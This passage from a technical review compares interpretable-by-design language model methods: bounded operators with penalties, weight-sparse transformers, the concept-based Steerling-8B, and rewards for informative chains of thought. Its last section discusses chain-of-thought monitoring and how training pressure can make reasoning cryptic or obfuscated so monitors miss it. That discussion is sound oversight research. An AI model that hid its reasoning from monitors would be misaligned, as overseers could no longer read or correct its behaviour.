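$$E[v(1-v)] = E[v] - E[v^2] = \mu - (\text{var} + \mu^2) = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}$$

Here are five examples:

| Operand | $\mu$ | $\mu(1-\mu)$ | var | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on half the tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
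| 1 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 on half the tokens, 0.1 on the rest | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 | 0.165 |

The penalty is zero both for an operand that is on half the time, which can be a useful detector, and for one that is always off, which carries no information.

At a fixed mean, a higher variance lowers the penalty, because the variance has a minus sign in the identity. Oskin's conclusion that the penalty is "a variance-minimizer in disguise" therefore doesn't quite follow. The variance can still shrink, though, because the mean can move. The slope of $v(1-v)$ is $1-2v$, so the penalty pushes values below 0.5 down and values above 0.5 up. Both values in the last row of the table are below 0.5, so unless the main loss counteracts the penalty, both fall to 0 and the difference between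 them disappears.

A dead operand rarely recovers, because training multiplies every gradient that reaches its weights by the slope of its sigmoid. For an output of $v$, that slope is $v(1-v)$, which is 0.25 at $v = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $v = 0.001$. Even a strong signal from the main loss therefore barely moves the operand.

In Oskin's experiment, only 2% of feed-forward operands were legible with the penalty, and most of the others were constant. Perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, was 240, compared with 153 when he left the penalty off the feed-forward operands. The legible share of attention operands also fell from 27% to 20%, because the attention layers depend on the output of the feed-forward layers.

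*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) describes a similar failure. Oskin first tried to make attention heads readable by tying their outputs directly to the vocabulary. The heads stopped responding to the input, because they could easily lower the loss by adding the same output everywhere, matching how common each word is overall. He then bounded the values that a head reads and left its output weights unrestricted.

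### The variance floor

Oskin's repair charges an operand for being constant. For each operand $c$ it computes the variance over the batch and adds

$$\lambda_{\text{floor}} \cdot \text{mean}_c \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{var}_c}{0.003}\right)$$

A constant operand contributes 1 to the mean, an operand with variance 0.0015 contributes 0.5, and one with variance 0.003 or more contributes nothing. An operand that is on for 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099, so the floor does not penalize it. A minimum on an operand's mean value, rather than its variance, could force a rare but real detector to switch on too often. The floor has to apply from the first training step because keeping an operand alive is much easier than reviving it.

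With the floor on both kinds of layer, 25% of feed-forward operands and 45% of attention operands were legible, and LAMBADA perplexity fell from 240 to 144. Some of the rise in legibility follows from the design, because the floor trains the model to meet one of the legibility test's two conditions.

Oskin also tried the floor on only the attention layers and on only the feed-forward layers. Either version lowered held-out perplexity from 23.2 to about 20.4, close to the 20.1 he got with both. But with the floor on attention alone, only 8% of the feed-forward operands were legible, so the main loss is a poor guide to legibility.

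### Letting each unit choose

Oskin's earlier models set aside a fixed share of conventional GELU units. In a further version, each unit has a learned gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and its output is a blend:

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{bounded operation}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{GELU}$$

The gates start at about 0.9, and a penalty on $1-\alpha$ discourages a return to GELU. The penalty is larger for units with more influence on the layer's output. In the most legible version, the penalty rises during training, and 78% of feed-forward operands and 50% of attention operands pass the test. The test applies to the operands, not to the unit's actual output, which still includes some GELU.

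| Weight on the tax | Average gate at the end | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 81.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 23.7% | 80.8% |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.81 | 23.2% | 80.9% |
| Conventional GELU model | – | 25.4% | 80.7% |

No gate ended below about 0.2 in any run, and Oskin infers that "the model wants the legible operators". The untaxed run suggests otherwise, because training lowered its average gate from 0.9 to 0.51, closer to GELU. But that run also had the lowest scores, so moving toward GELU didn't help it on these tests. Among the taxed runs, LAMBADA accuracy falls as the tax rises, but the differences are small and each setting has only one run.

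### Comparison with ordinary training

The repaired model looks impressive beside the collapsed one, but most of that improvement undoes damage that the penalty itself caused. The cost of legibility is the difference from Oskin's conventional GELU model, whose scores appear in his two earlier papers:

| Model | Legible feed-forward operands | Legible attention operands | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP |
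|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional GELU | – | – | 109 | 80.7% |
| Crispness penalty alone | 2% | 20% | 240 | 78.2% |
| With variance floor | 25% | 45% | 144 | 81.9% |
| With learned gate | 78% | 50% | 143 | 80.9% |

The variance floor removed about three quarters of the excess perplexity, but the repaired model's LAMBADA perplexity is still 32% above the baseline. On ordinary held-out text, its perplexity is 20.1, which is 6% above the baseline's 19.0. That is a larger increase than multi-token prediction caused at any of the four sizes Teoh tested. The repaired model beats the baseline only on grammar, by about one point.

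The grammar scores are roughly on par with the conventional model's, but the perplexities are worse. Oskin nonetheless describes quality as at parity throughout, including on perplexity and LAMBADA. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the constrained architecture, because LAMBADA perplexity was already 153 without the crispness penalty on the feed-forward operands.

In the attention experiments in *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin bounded the values in half, three quarters or all of the attention heads and kept the feed-forward layers conventional. Varying the penalty as well gave 15 combinations. Only two had a lower LAMBADA perplexity than the baseline's 109, and both left half the heads conventional. With every head bounded, perplexity ranged from 130 to 210. The best combination raised LAMBADA accuracy from 25.4% to 27.3%, but it was the best of 15 single runs and scored lower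 than the baseline on BLiMP.

On ARC-Easy, the set of simple science questions, all 15 combinations scored 0.5 to 4.1 points below the baseline. All 12 models in which Oskin constrained both attention and feed-forward layers also scored below it. Oskin attributes the pattern to noise from single runs. That is possible, since all 27 comparisons use the same baseline run, which may have scored high by chance, but a small real drop in performance would produce the same pattern.

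A second transparency penalty can reduce the harm from the first. Oskin added a sparsity penalty to attention heads that use single bounded values, pushing every value toward 0. With all heads bounded, this raised the legible share from 46% to 59% and cut LAMBADA perplexity from 210 to 146. But in heads that use "A and B" pairs, the same penalty reduced the share of operand values that were clearly on from 12% to 0.9%. An "A and B" output is already rare because it needs both operands on at once, and pushing both down makes it rarer.

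More training didn't close the gap with the conventional model. After a second pass through the text, two models with readable units in both kinds of layer had LAMBADA perplexities of 98 and 95, compared with 78 for the conventional model, which also scored higher on BLiMP.

### What a legible unit reveals

An operand can pass the legibility test without having a nameable meaning. Oskin also checked whether what each feed-forward unit writes corresponds to a recognizable category of words. In the model where 78% of operands were legible, 38.7% of units passed this second check, or 65.3% after he corrected for the different coordinates each layer uses.

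The legible units made editing more precise. Oskin changed individual units to promote a chosen word, then measured how much the model's predictions shifted on tokens where the edited unit was off. For edits with equal effect on the intended tokens, this side effect was 184 times smaller than in a GELU model in the seventh to ninth of the 12 layers, but only 1.4 times smaller in the first three. The total change across all tokens was similar in the two models, so the advantage comes from which tokens the edits affect.

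Some of the computation remained hidden in the way Elhage and colleagues had warned about. Switching off any single "A and B" unit hardly affected the loss, but switching off all of them raised it by 0.65. Oskin needed about 256 independent directions to restore the units' effect near the end of the network, compared with four in the first layer. In one late layer, looking at the most active patterns would miss nearly everything that mattered for prediction. The units' strongest shared pattern of activity accounted for at least 74% of their variance at every layer, but restoring it in the late layer recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance.

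### The decorrelation penalty

Networks often reuse a feature. A unit that detects royalty, for example, could serve contexts about both kings and queens. This makes editing harder, because changing the feature affects everything that reads it. Oskin therefore tested a penalty on correlation between operands:

$$\lambda_d \cdot \text{mean}_{i \neq j}\, R_{ij}^2$$

$R_{ij}$ is the correlation between operands $i$ and $j$ over a batch. Units that serve the same contexts tend to be active together, so the penalty discourages units from sharing contexts.

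At the strongest setting, the average correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.016. The average number of later units that used a given concept fell from 21 to 1.4, but the number of inputs needed to describe a unit rose from about 2 to 15. Changing a concept in the original model required editing a group of 562 units in the median case, while editing a single unit was enough in the decorrelated model.

Individual operands became less legible, with about 62% passing the test instead of 78%, but predictions could still become easier to explain. When the decorrelated model continued "The cat is much bigger" with "than", about 15 components accounted for the prediction, including units that respond to words such as "longer" and "less". In a conventional model, about 1,200 components accounted for the same prediction.

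LAMBADA perplexity improved slightly, from 143 to 133, and Oskin reports no loss of quality. But this comparison is with the already legible model, and 133 is still well above the conventional model's 109. Shared features may also let a model combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. Oskin raises this possibility but has not measured out-of-distribution performance, so removing shared features could hurt the model more than these scores indicate.

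### Instability

Constraining too much of a feed-forward layer can make training fail. In Oskin's first experiments, a layer made entirely of bounded pairs initially trained normally but diverged within about 16,000 of the planned 272,687 steps. Training lasted longer with a smaller share of pairs and was stable when they made up no more than about half the layer. Limiting the size of the layer's output delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. Oskin suspects that the vanishing slope of operands near 0 or 1 causes the divergence.

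The limit may depend on which penalties are used. *Legible-by-Construction* reports that a fully bounded feed-forward layer diverged when the crispness and sparsity penalties were combined but trained with the crispness penalty alone. The later paper calls its collapsed and repaired models fully Boolean but places them below the point where training fails, so it is unclear how much of each layer Oskin constrained. All of these models have 125 million parameters, and nobody has shown whether the share of a layer that can be constrained stably grows or shrinks with model size.

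### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues restrict the connections between units instead of the units' values. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They keep all the weights at the start and gradually keep fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This method has no auxiliary loss and therefore no $\lambda$, but the share of nonzero weights controls the trade-off in a similar way.

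To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two next tokens in Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. They fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value, then counted the remaining connections. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size refers to this count. Disabling only the units in the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which shows that the model depended on them.

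One circuit with only nine connections determines whether a single or double quotation mark closes a piece of text. Early in the network, one unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Although the sparse model was less efficient, understanding its circuit exposed a weakness in ordinary models too.

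Setting more weights to zero raises the loss in a model of fixed size. But if the model gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, the loss falls and the circuits become easier to read. Training can select from more possible connections in the wider model, and each unit has fewer nonzero connections on average. A larger model can therefore ease the conflict between readability and performance, as we would expect if the two compete for capacity.

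Sparse models still need far more compute than ordinary ones, partly because current hardware multiplies whole blocks of numbers and saves little time when scattered entries are zero. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not ease the trade-off the way widening the model did.

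*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that, in weight-sparse models trained on code and on simple stories, a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, unlike in ordinary models. Larger circuits are harder to read. In Gao and colleagues' more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

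## Training a language model to predict through named concepts

With Oskin's penalties, people have to work out after training what each unit detects. A developer can instead choose the concepts first, label the training data with them, and train the model to predict through those labels.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020. Their concept bottleneck model works in two steps:

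$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

A network $\phi$ turns an input $x$, such as a photograph of a bird, into a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "yellow wings" or "hooked bill". A function $\psi$ then predicts the answer $y$, here the species, from those scores alone. A concept loss compares the scores with concept labels, and the main loss compares the predicted species with the correct one. If $\psi$ is a weighted sum, a person can see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

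An incomplete list limits accuracy. Suppose two equally common species match on every listed concept. Given only the correct concept values, no $\psi$ can do better than a coin toss between them, so the main loss on these birds can't fall below 0.69. In general, the lowest possible main loss rises by

$$H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid x)$$

where $H(y \mid c)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know the concepts, and $H(y \mid x)$ is what remains once we know the whole input. For a language model this limit would be severe. Knowing that a passage is about publishing hardly helps to decide whether its next word is "of" or "the".

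### Information leakage

Training can get around the limit by encoding extra information in the exact values of the scores. In the bird example, the network could score "yellow wings" at 0.99 for one species and 0.98 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate yellow wings, and they raise that concept's average loss by only about 0.015 compared with perfect scores. But $\psi$ can multiply the small difference by a large weight to tell the species apart, which removes nearly all of the 0.69 from the main loss. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss mostly shrinks the difference between the scores.

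Leakage makes a bottleneck seem to reduce accuracy less than it really does, because some of the model's accuracy comes from information that isn't covered by the concept names. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. Changing the score would affect the output as expected from the explanation, but a person who read "sports" would misunderstand what information the model was using.

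To remedy this, Koh and colleagues trained $\phi$ on the concept labels alone, and $\psi$ on the true labels instead of the predicted scores. The main loss then never reaches $\phi$ and can't push extra information into the scores, but the model loses all the accuracy that depends on concepts missing from the list. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues tried another approach for models that generate data, adding unlabeled concepts to carry information missing from the list and a loss to keep the labeled and unlabeled concepts from overlapping. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail later led the design of the same arrangement in Steerling-8B, the language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026.

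### Labeling the training text

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a general language model, so Madsen and colleagues built one from the text itself. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, tag each passage with short phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral rated as incoherent. Mistral named the remaining clusters, and they then repeatedly merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts were left. Science accounts for 38% of these concepts and medicine for 8%.

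Tagging the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so Madsen and colleagues trained an annotator with about 0.6 billion parameters on 2.3 million of the tagged passages and used it to label the rest. Its labels are noisier than the original tags. On a scale from 1 (concept absent) to 5 (concept central to the passage), Mistral rated the original tags 3.62 on average and the annotator's labels 2.94. The annotator also misses some concepts, which the concept loss then treats as absent.

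Nine annotators tried to name a small sample of 100 concepts from their most typical words alone. They judged the words to form a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and to be incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from related concepts averaged 2.72 or less. So Mistral's names fit the words well, at least where the words have a clear theme.

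### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to predict them from the tokens that are still visible. For each hidden token, the body of the network computes a list of 4,096 activations, $h$. An ordinary model would pass $h$ straight to its output layer, but Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

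$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each known concept $i$ has a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The 101,196 unknown concepts also have scores $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$, but no labels. The remainder $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$ is the part of $h$ that the concepts do not reproduce.

The output layer is linear, so the score for a possible token $y$, which determines the token's probability, splits in the same way:

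$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $W_y$ is the list of output weights for token $y$. Suppose the concept "academic and commercial publishing" has a score of 0.9, and its vector's dot product with the weights for "ISBN" is 5. The concept then adds 4.5 to the score for "ISBN", which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 90. Contributions can also be negative. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the publishing concept, "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely. But unrelated tokens such as "breakpoints" became more likely, so they had to add a rule to prevent this.

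The three parts add up exactly to $h$, but only because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two leave over. Unless something alters one of the parts, the output is the same as it would be without the split. Steerling-8B is not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense, because information that no concept captures can still reach the output. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) classes it as a residual model, in which the gradient can also flow directly back from the output to the input. The split also does not explain how the network arrived at its concept scores.

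Madsen and colleagues tested a stricter bottleneck by training a smaller model, with a 1.5-billion-parameter body, both with and without the remainder. Without the remainder, the main loss was much higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off around 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%. That version still had all 101,196 unknown concepts available, so a bottleneck of named concepts alone would presumably do even worse.

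*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports that removing the remainder from the finished network had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the result of leaving the remainder out from the start, because the finished model had it during training. Leaving it out from the start may also have removed the most direct gradient from the main loss to the body of the network.

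### The four terms of the loss

The full training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{indep}}$$

with all three weights set to 1. The main loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens from $\bar{h}$.

The concept loss has to compare scores for single tokens with labels for whole passages. It first computes the probability that a concept appears at least once among the passage's hidden tokens:

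$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

If three hidden tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for a concept, the combined score is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. The loss for that concept is then $-\log 0.64 = 0.45$ if the label marks it as present and $-\log 0.36 = 1.02$ if the label marks it as absent. These losses are averaged over all the concepts. The model can activate a concept anywhere in a passage, so this objective conflicts less with the main task than a requirement on every token would.

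The reconstruction loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$, trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of $h$ that the correct known concepts leave out. It is the squared distance between $\hat{u}$ and $h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}$, where $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ is the sum of the vectors for the labeled concepts. The independence loss, $L_{\text{indep}}$, penalizes covariance between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

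During pretraining, Madsen and colleagues block the gradients of these last two losses so that they change only the part of the network that computes the unknown concepts. Of the three auxiliary losses, only the concept loss can therefore directly interfere with the main task in the shared parameters. A later training stage adds a second independence term, which also affects the shared parameters.

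To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues adapted Koh and colleagues' remedy. At the start of training, they always replace $\hat{k}$ with $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ before the output layer. They gradually reduce this to half the time, and to zero in the later stage, because a finished model has no labels to rely on. In the smaller test models, reducing it to zero during pretraining left the main loss and benchmark scores unchanged, but the concepts lost much of their meaning. A rating of how well each concept's vector matched its name stopped rising near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when they stopped at half.

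### The cost at matched compute

To measure the effect on the main task, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of model: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. All used the same text source, optimizer and learning rate. For each family they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each, since a budget can pay for a large model trained briefly or a small one trained for longer. They estimated the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted a power law, $L^* = aC^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute:

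| Family | Loss exponent $\alpha$ | 90% interval | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 13% |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 11% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 15% |

In the fits, the concept models improve faster with scale than the baselines, so their disadvantage shrinks, and they would eventually overtake the baselines if the trend continued. Madsen and colleagues instead conclude that concepts impose a small offset that stays fixed with scale, but a fixed percentage offset would give a concept model and its baseline the same exponent.

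The fitted trend is a poor guide to the loss of larger models. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this hurts the smallest concept models and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. When they extended the fitted line to Steerling-8B's compute, it predicted a loss of 2.25, but the real loss was 2.72. A more flexible formula, with separate terms for model size and amount of text, predicted 2.61.

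The controlled comparison also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" that Madsen and colleagues cite. Its compute budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly a 50-fold range, and the budgets for models with and without concepts overlap over only about a tenfold range. The experiment shows no sign that concepts hurt prediction more as compute grows in this range. Steerling-8B used 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, but it has no counterpart without concepts, so the effect of concepts on prediction at 8 billion parameters is unmeasured.

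The size of the offset is harder to judge than its trend, because Madsen and colleagues plot the losses but don't report the offset as a number. Even an offset that looks small on a graph can take a lot of compute to make up. With the next-token exponent of −0.060, making up a 1% higher loss takes about 18% more compute, and making up a 5% higher loss takes more than twice the original compute.

The budgets include the concept module's computation, which is about 3% of Steerling-8B's training compute by Madsen and colleagues' formula, but they don't include annotation. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, running the annotator over 1.5 trillion tokens adds about 2.4%, and tagging the original sample with the much larger Mistral model adds about another 0.5%. These additions are modest, and other models could reuse the labels. Building the list of concepts also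 took a lot of work that isn't counted as compute.

The paired comparison also leaves out any drop in performance from switching from next-token prediction to diffusion. Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly for transparency, since a model that has learned to handle hidden tokens can be used to see how its output changes when a particular word is missing. Any drop in performance from the switch is therefore part of the tradeoff for transparency, but the experiment can't measure it because the diffusion and next-token losses aren't directly comparable.

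### Whether larger models are easier to understand

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability, and all four improved with compute in both families of concept models. They then used the small diffusion models to predict the values for Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Source of the score | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Comparison with the annotator's labels | 0.002 | 0.002 |
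| Independence loss (lower is better) | Covariance of the known and unknown parts | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of token scores that comes from concepts | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Alignment of vectors with names, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | Ratings by Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

No person judged any of these trends. For the alignment measure, Mistral rates how well a concept's name, which it also generated, fits the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. The human study supports using such ratings, but it tested names against typical words in the training text, not against anything the trained model had learned.

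The concept loss is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In a held-out test, the annotator assigned about eight labels per passage. At that rate, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023, close to Steerling-8B's 0.002. The AUC of 96.2% on held-out text, reported in Guide Labs' announcement, is more informative. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where a concept is present gets a higher score than one where it is absent.

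More training does not always improve the measures. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and ended at 3.73. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply to about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to a schedule that hid more and more tokens while relying less on the true labels. Later training lowered the independence loss to 1.55, but tuning the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.86, even as alignment and concept contribution improved slightly.

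Madsen and colleagues' claim that interpretability scales with capability is therefore true in a limited sense. Among the models with concepts, those trained with more compute tend to have a lower main loss and better scores on these measures. Some improvement is expected because training directly minimizes the concept and independence losses, and larger models usually fit their training objectives better. The alignment trend is more interesting because no loss trains for it directly. But none of this is a gain over an opaque baseline. The baselines have no concepts to measure, and Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module makes the model slightly worse at the main task, even if the gap doesn't grow with scale.

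### How much goes through named concepts

The concept contribution of 87.6% sounds as if people could read most of each prediction. But the measure counts known and unknown concepts together:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

The measure counts known and unknown concepts together, so it can be high even when known concepts contribute little. If known concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, unknown concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the measure is 90%, but known concepts supply only a tenth of the score. It also uses absolute values, so it can be high when contributions cancel. If known concepts contribute 5, unknown concepts −5 and the remainder 1, the measure is 91%, but the net score comes entirely from the remainder.

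Madsen and colleagues don't report separate shares for the known and unknown concepts, so the named concepts' share could be large or small. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent everything the labels miss, presumably including much of the grammar and word order that next-word choices depend on. A perfect set of unknown concepts would bring the measure to 100% even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing.

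Some unknown concepts are readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode, and reports that thousands of others are easy to find. But people identified these concepts after training, much as they would with an ordinary model, and the labels don't guarantee anything about them.

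Steering gives some evidence that the named concepts affect what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues steer toward a concept by adding its vector to the activations while the model generates text. After pretraining, they tested 72 random concepts, and Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active however strongly the researchers steered.

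They then added short training phases in which the model practiced responding to injected concepts. Steering scores improved to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. In a trial with 10 billion training tokens, the extra objective barely changed the average over five benchmarks, which was 52.0% without these phases and 51.9% with them.

Controlling the subject of a model's text doesn't necessarily help to fix its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested several methods for correcting language models' errors, including overwriting known-concept scores in Steerling-8B, and concluded that such methods could not correct them. However, it describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, so the test may have required more of them than Guide Labs designed them to provide.

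### Comparison with other open models

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These are the averages over seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics, before any of the models had instruction tuning:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
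| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B about 11% below them, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. Against individual models, Steerling-8B ranges from 3 points ahead of Llama 2 to 16 points behind OLMo 2. The gap is larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averages 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, 26% below the 45.4 average for five of the same models.

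We can't tell from these gaps how much the concepts hurt performance, because the models also differ in training text and compute. Most of them predict the next token, although LLaDA, like Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model. Madsen and colleagues suggest that Steerling-8B performs well for its compute. They may be right, but better training text could produce the same result even if the concepts hurt performance.

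Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses clearly had causes other than its concepts. Its pretraining text contained little mathematics or code. Late in pretraining, the schedule hid most of the tokens, and over the same period the model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell by about a quarter from its peak. A trial of 10 billion further tokens showed how much this schedule, which is unrelated to the concepts, affected the score. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when the share of hidden tokens varied evenly, but fell to 28.0% when it stayed around 80%. To measure how much the concepts hurt performance at this size, Guide Labs would have to train the same model on the same text without them, and Steerling-8B's pretraining alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

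## Rewards for informative and readable reasoning

A chain of thought gives people something to read without requiring a list of concepts or an annotator. But the usual reward for training a model to reason depends only on its final answer.

### Why correct answers are not enough

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and earns a reward if the answer is right. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes this as a search for the chains most useful for getting a high reward. Useful chains are often readable. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down partial products, which a person can check.

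But this reward doesn't depend on readability itself. Two chains that are equally likely to lead to the right answer get the same reward on average, even if one explains every step and the other is a few cryptic fragments. Once a model can do a step without writing it down, leaving the step out doesn't lower its reward. If the developer also penalizes length to save compute, the fragments get a higher reward.

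Anwar and colleagues compare chain-of-thought monitoring to transfer learning, where a network learns features for one task and then has to use them for another. The chain develops because it helps the model produce a good answer, and a monitor then uses it to predict the model's behavior. Monitoring can fail because the chain lacks the relevant information, because nobody can follow it, or because the monitor misjudges a clear chain.

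Training can reward chains of thought that help a monitor judge correctly, but Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work that found only limited and inconsistent gains from this. A transparency score can also stop measuring transparency once training maximizes it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warn in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that direct pressure on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing.

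### Two early measurements

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a method called a prover-verifier game to measure how training a model to write readable solutions affects its accuracy. A strong model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems and was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a much weaker model, the verifier. The verifier learned to reject wrong solutions written to fool it. As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions judged them more accurately. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when rewarded for correctness alone.

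DeepSeek reported a smaller drop in performance in 2025. Its reasoning model R1 tended to mix languages within a chain of thought, so the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. A chain with 180 of its 200 words in that language earns 0.9. The reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance, which the developers accepted because the chains were easier to read.

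The two rewards encourage very different things. A chain of thought can be entirely in English and still skip the step that matters, so it isn't surprising that DeepSeek's reward hurt task performance less, though it also helped oversight less.

### Mutual information

Anwar and colleagues reward a chain for the information it carries about the answer. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a prompt with A or B. If its reasoning always makes clear which answer is coming, reading the chain removes all the uncertainty, which is one bit. If it writes the same platitudes before either answer, reading the chain removes none. In symbols,

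$$I(O;Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the chain and $O$ the output. The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has read only the prompt, and the second is what remains after they also read the chain.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a language model, so Anwar and colleagues estimate it from a group of $n$ chains and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for chain $i$ is

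$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{\pi}_i}$$

Here $\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$ is the probability the model gives output $i$ after chain $k$, $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the average of that probability over all $n$ chains, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. For example, if a model writes four chains, the first output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the logarithm is $\log(0.8/0.25) = 1.16$. If the output is ten tokens long, the reward is 0.116. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be zero.

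A chain therefore receives no reward when every chain for the prompt leads to the same output, however well it explains that output. Mutual information can also rise because the model's outputs become more varied, which increases the first term in the definition. That could hurt a model on questions with one right answer, and the reward doesn't prevent this because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

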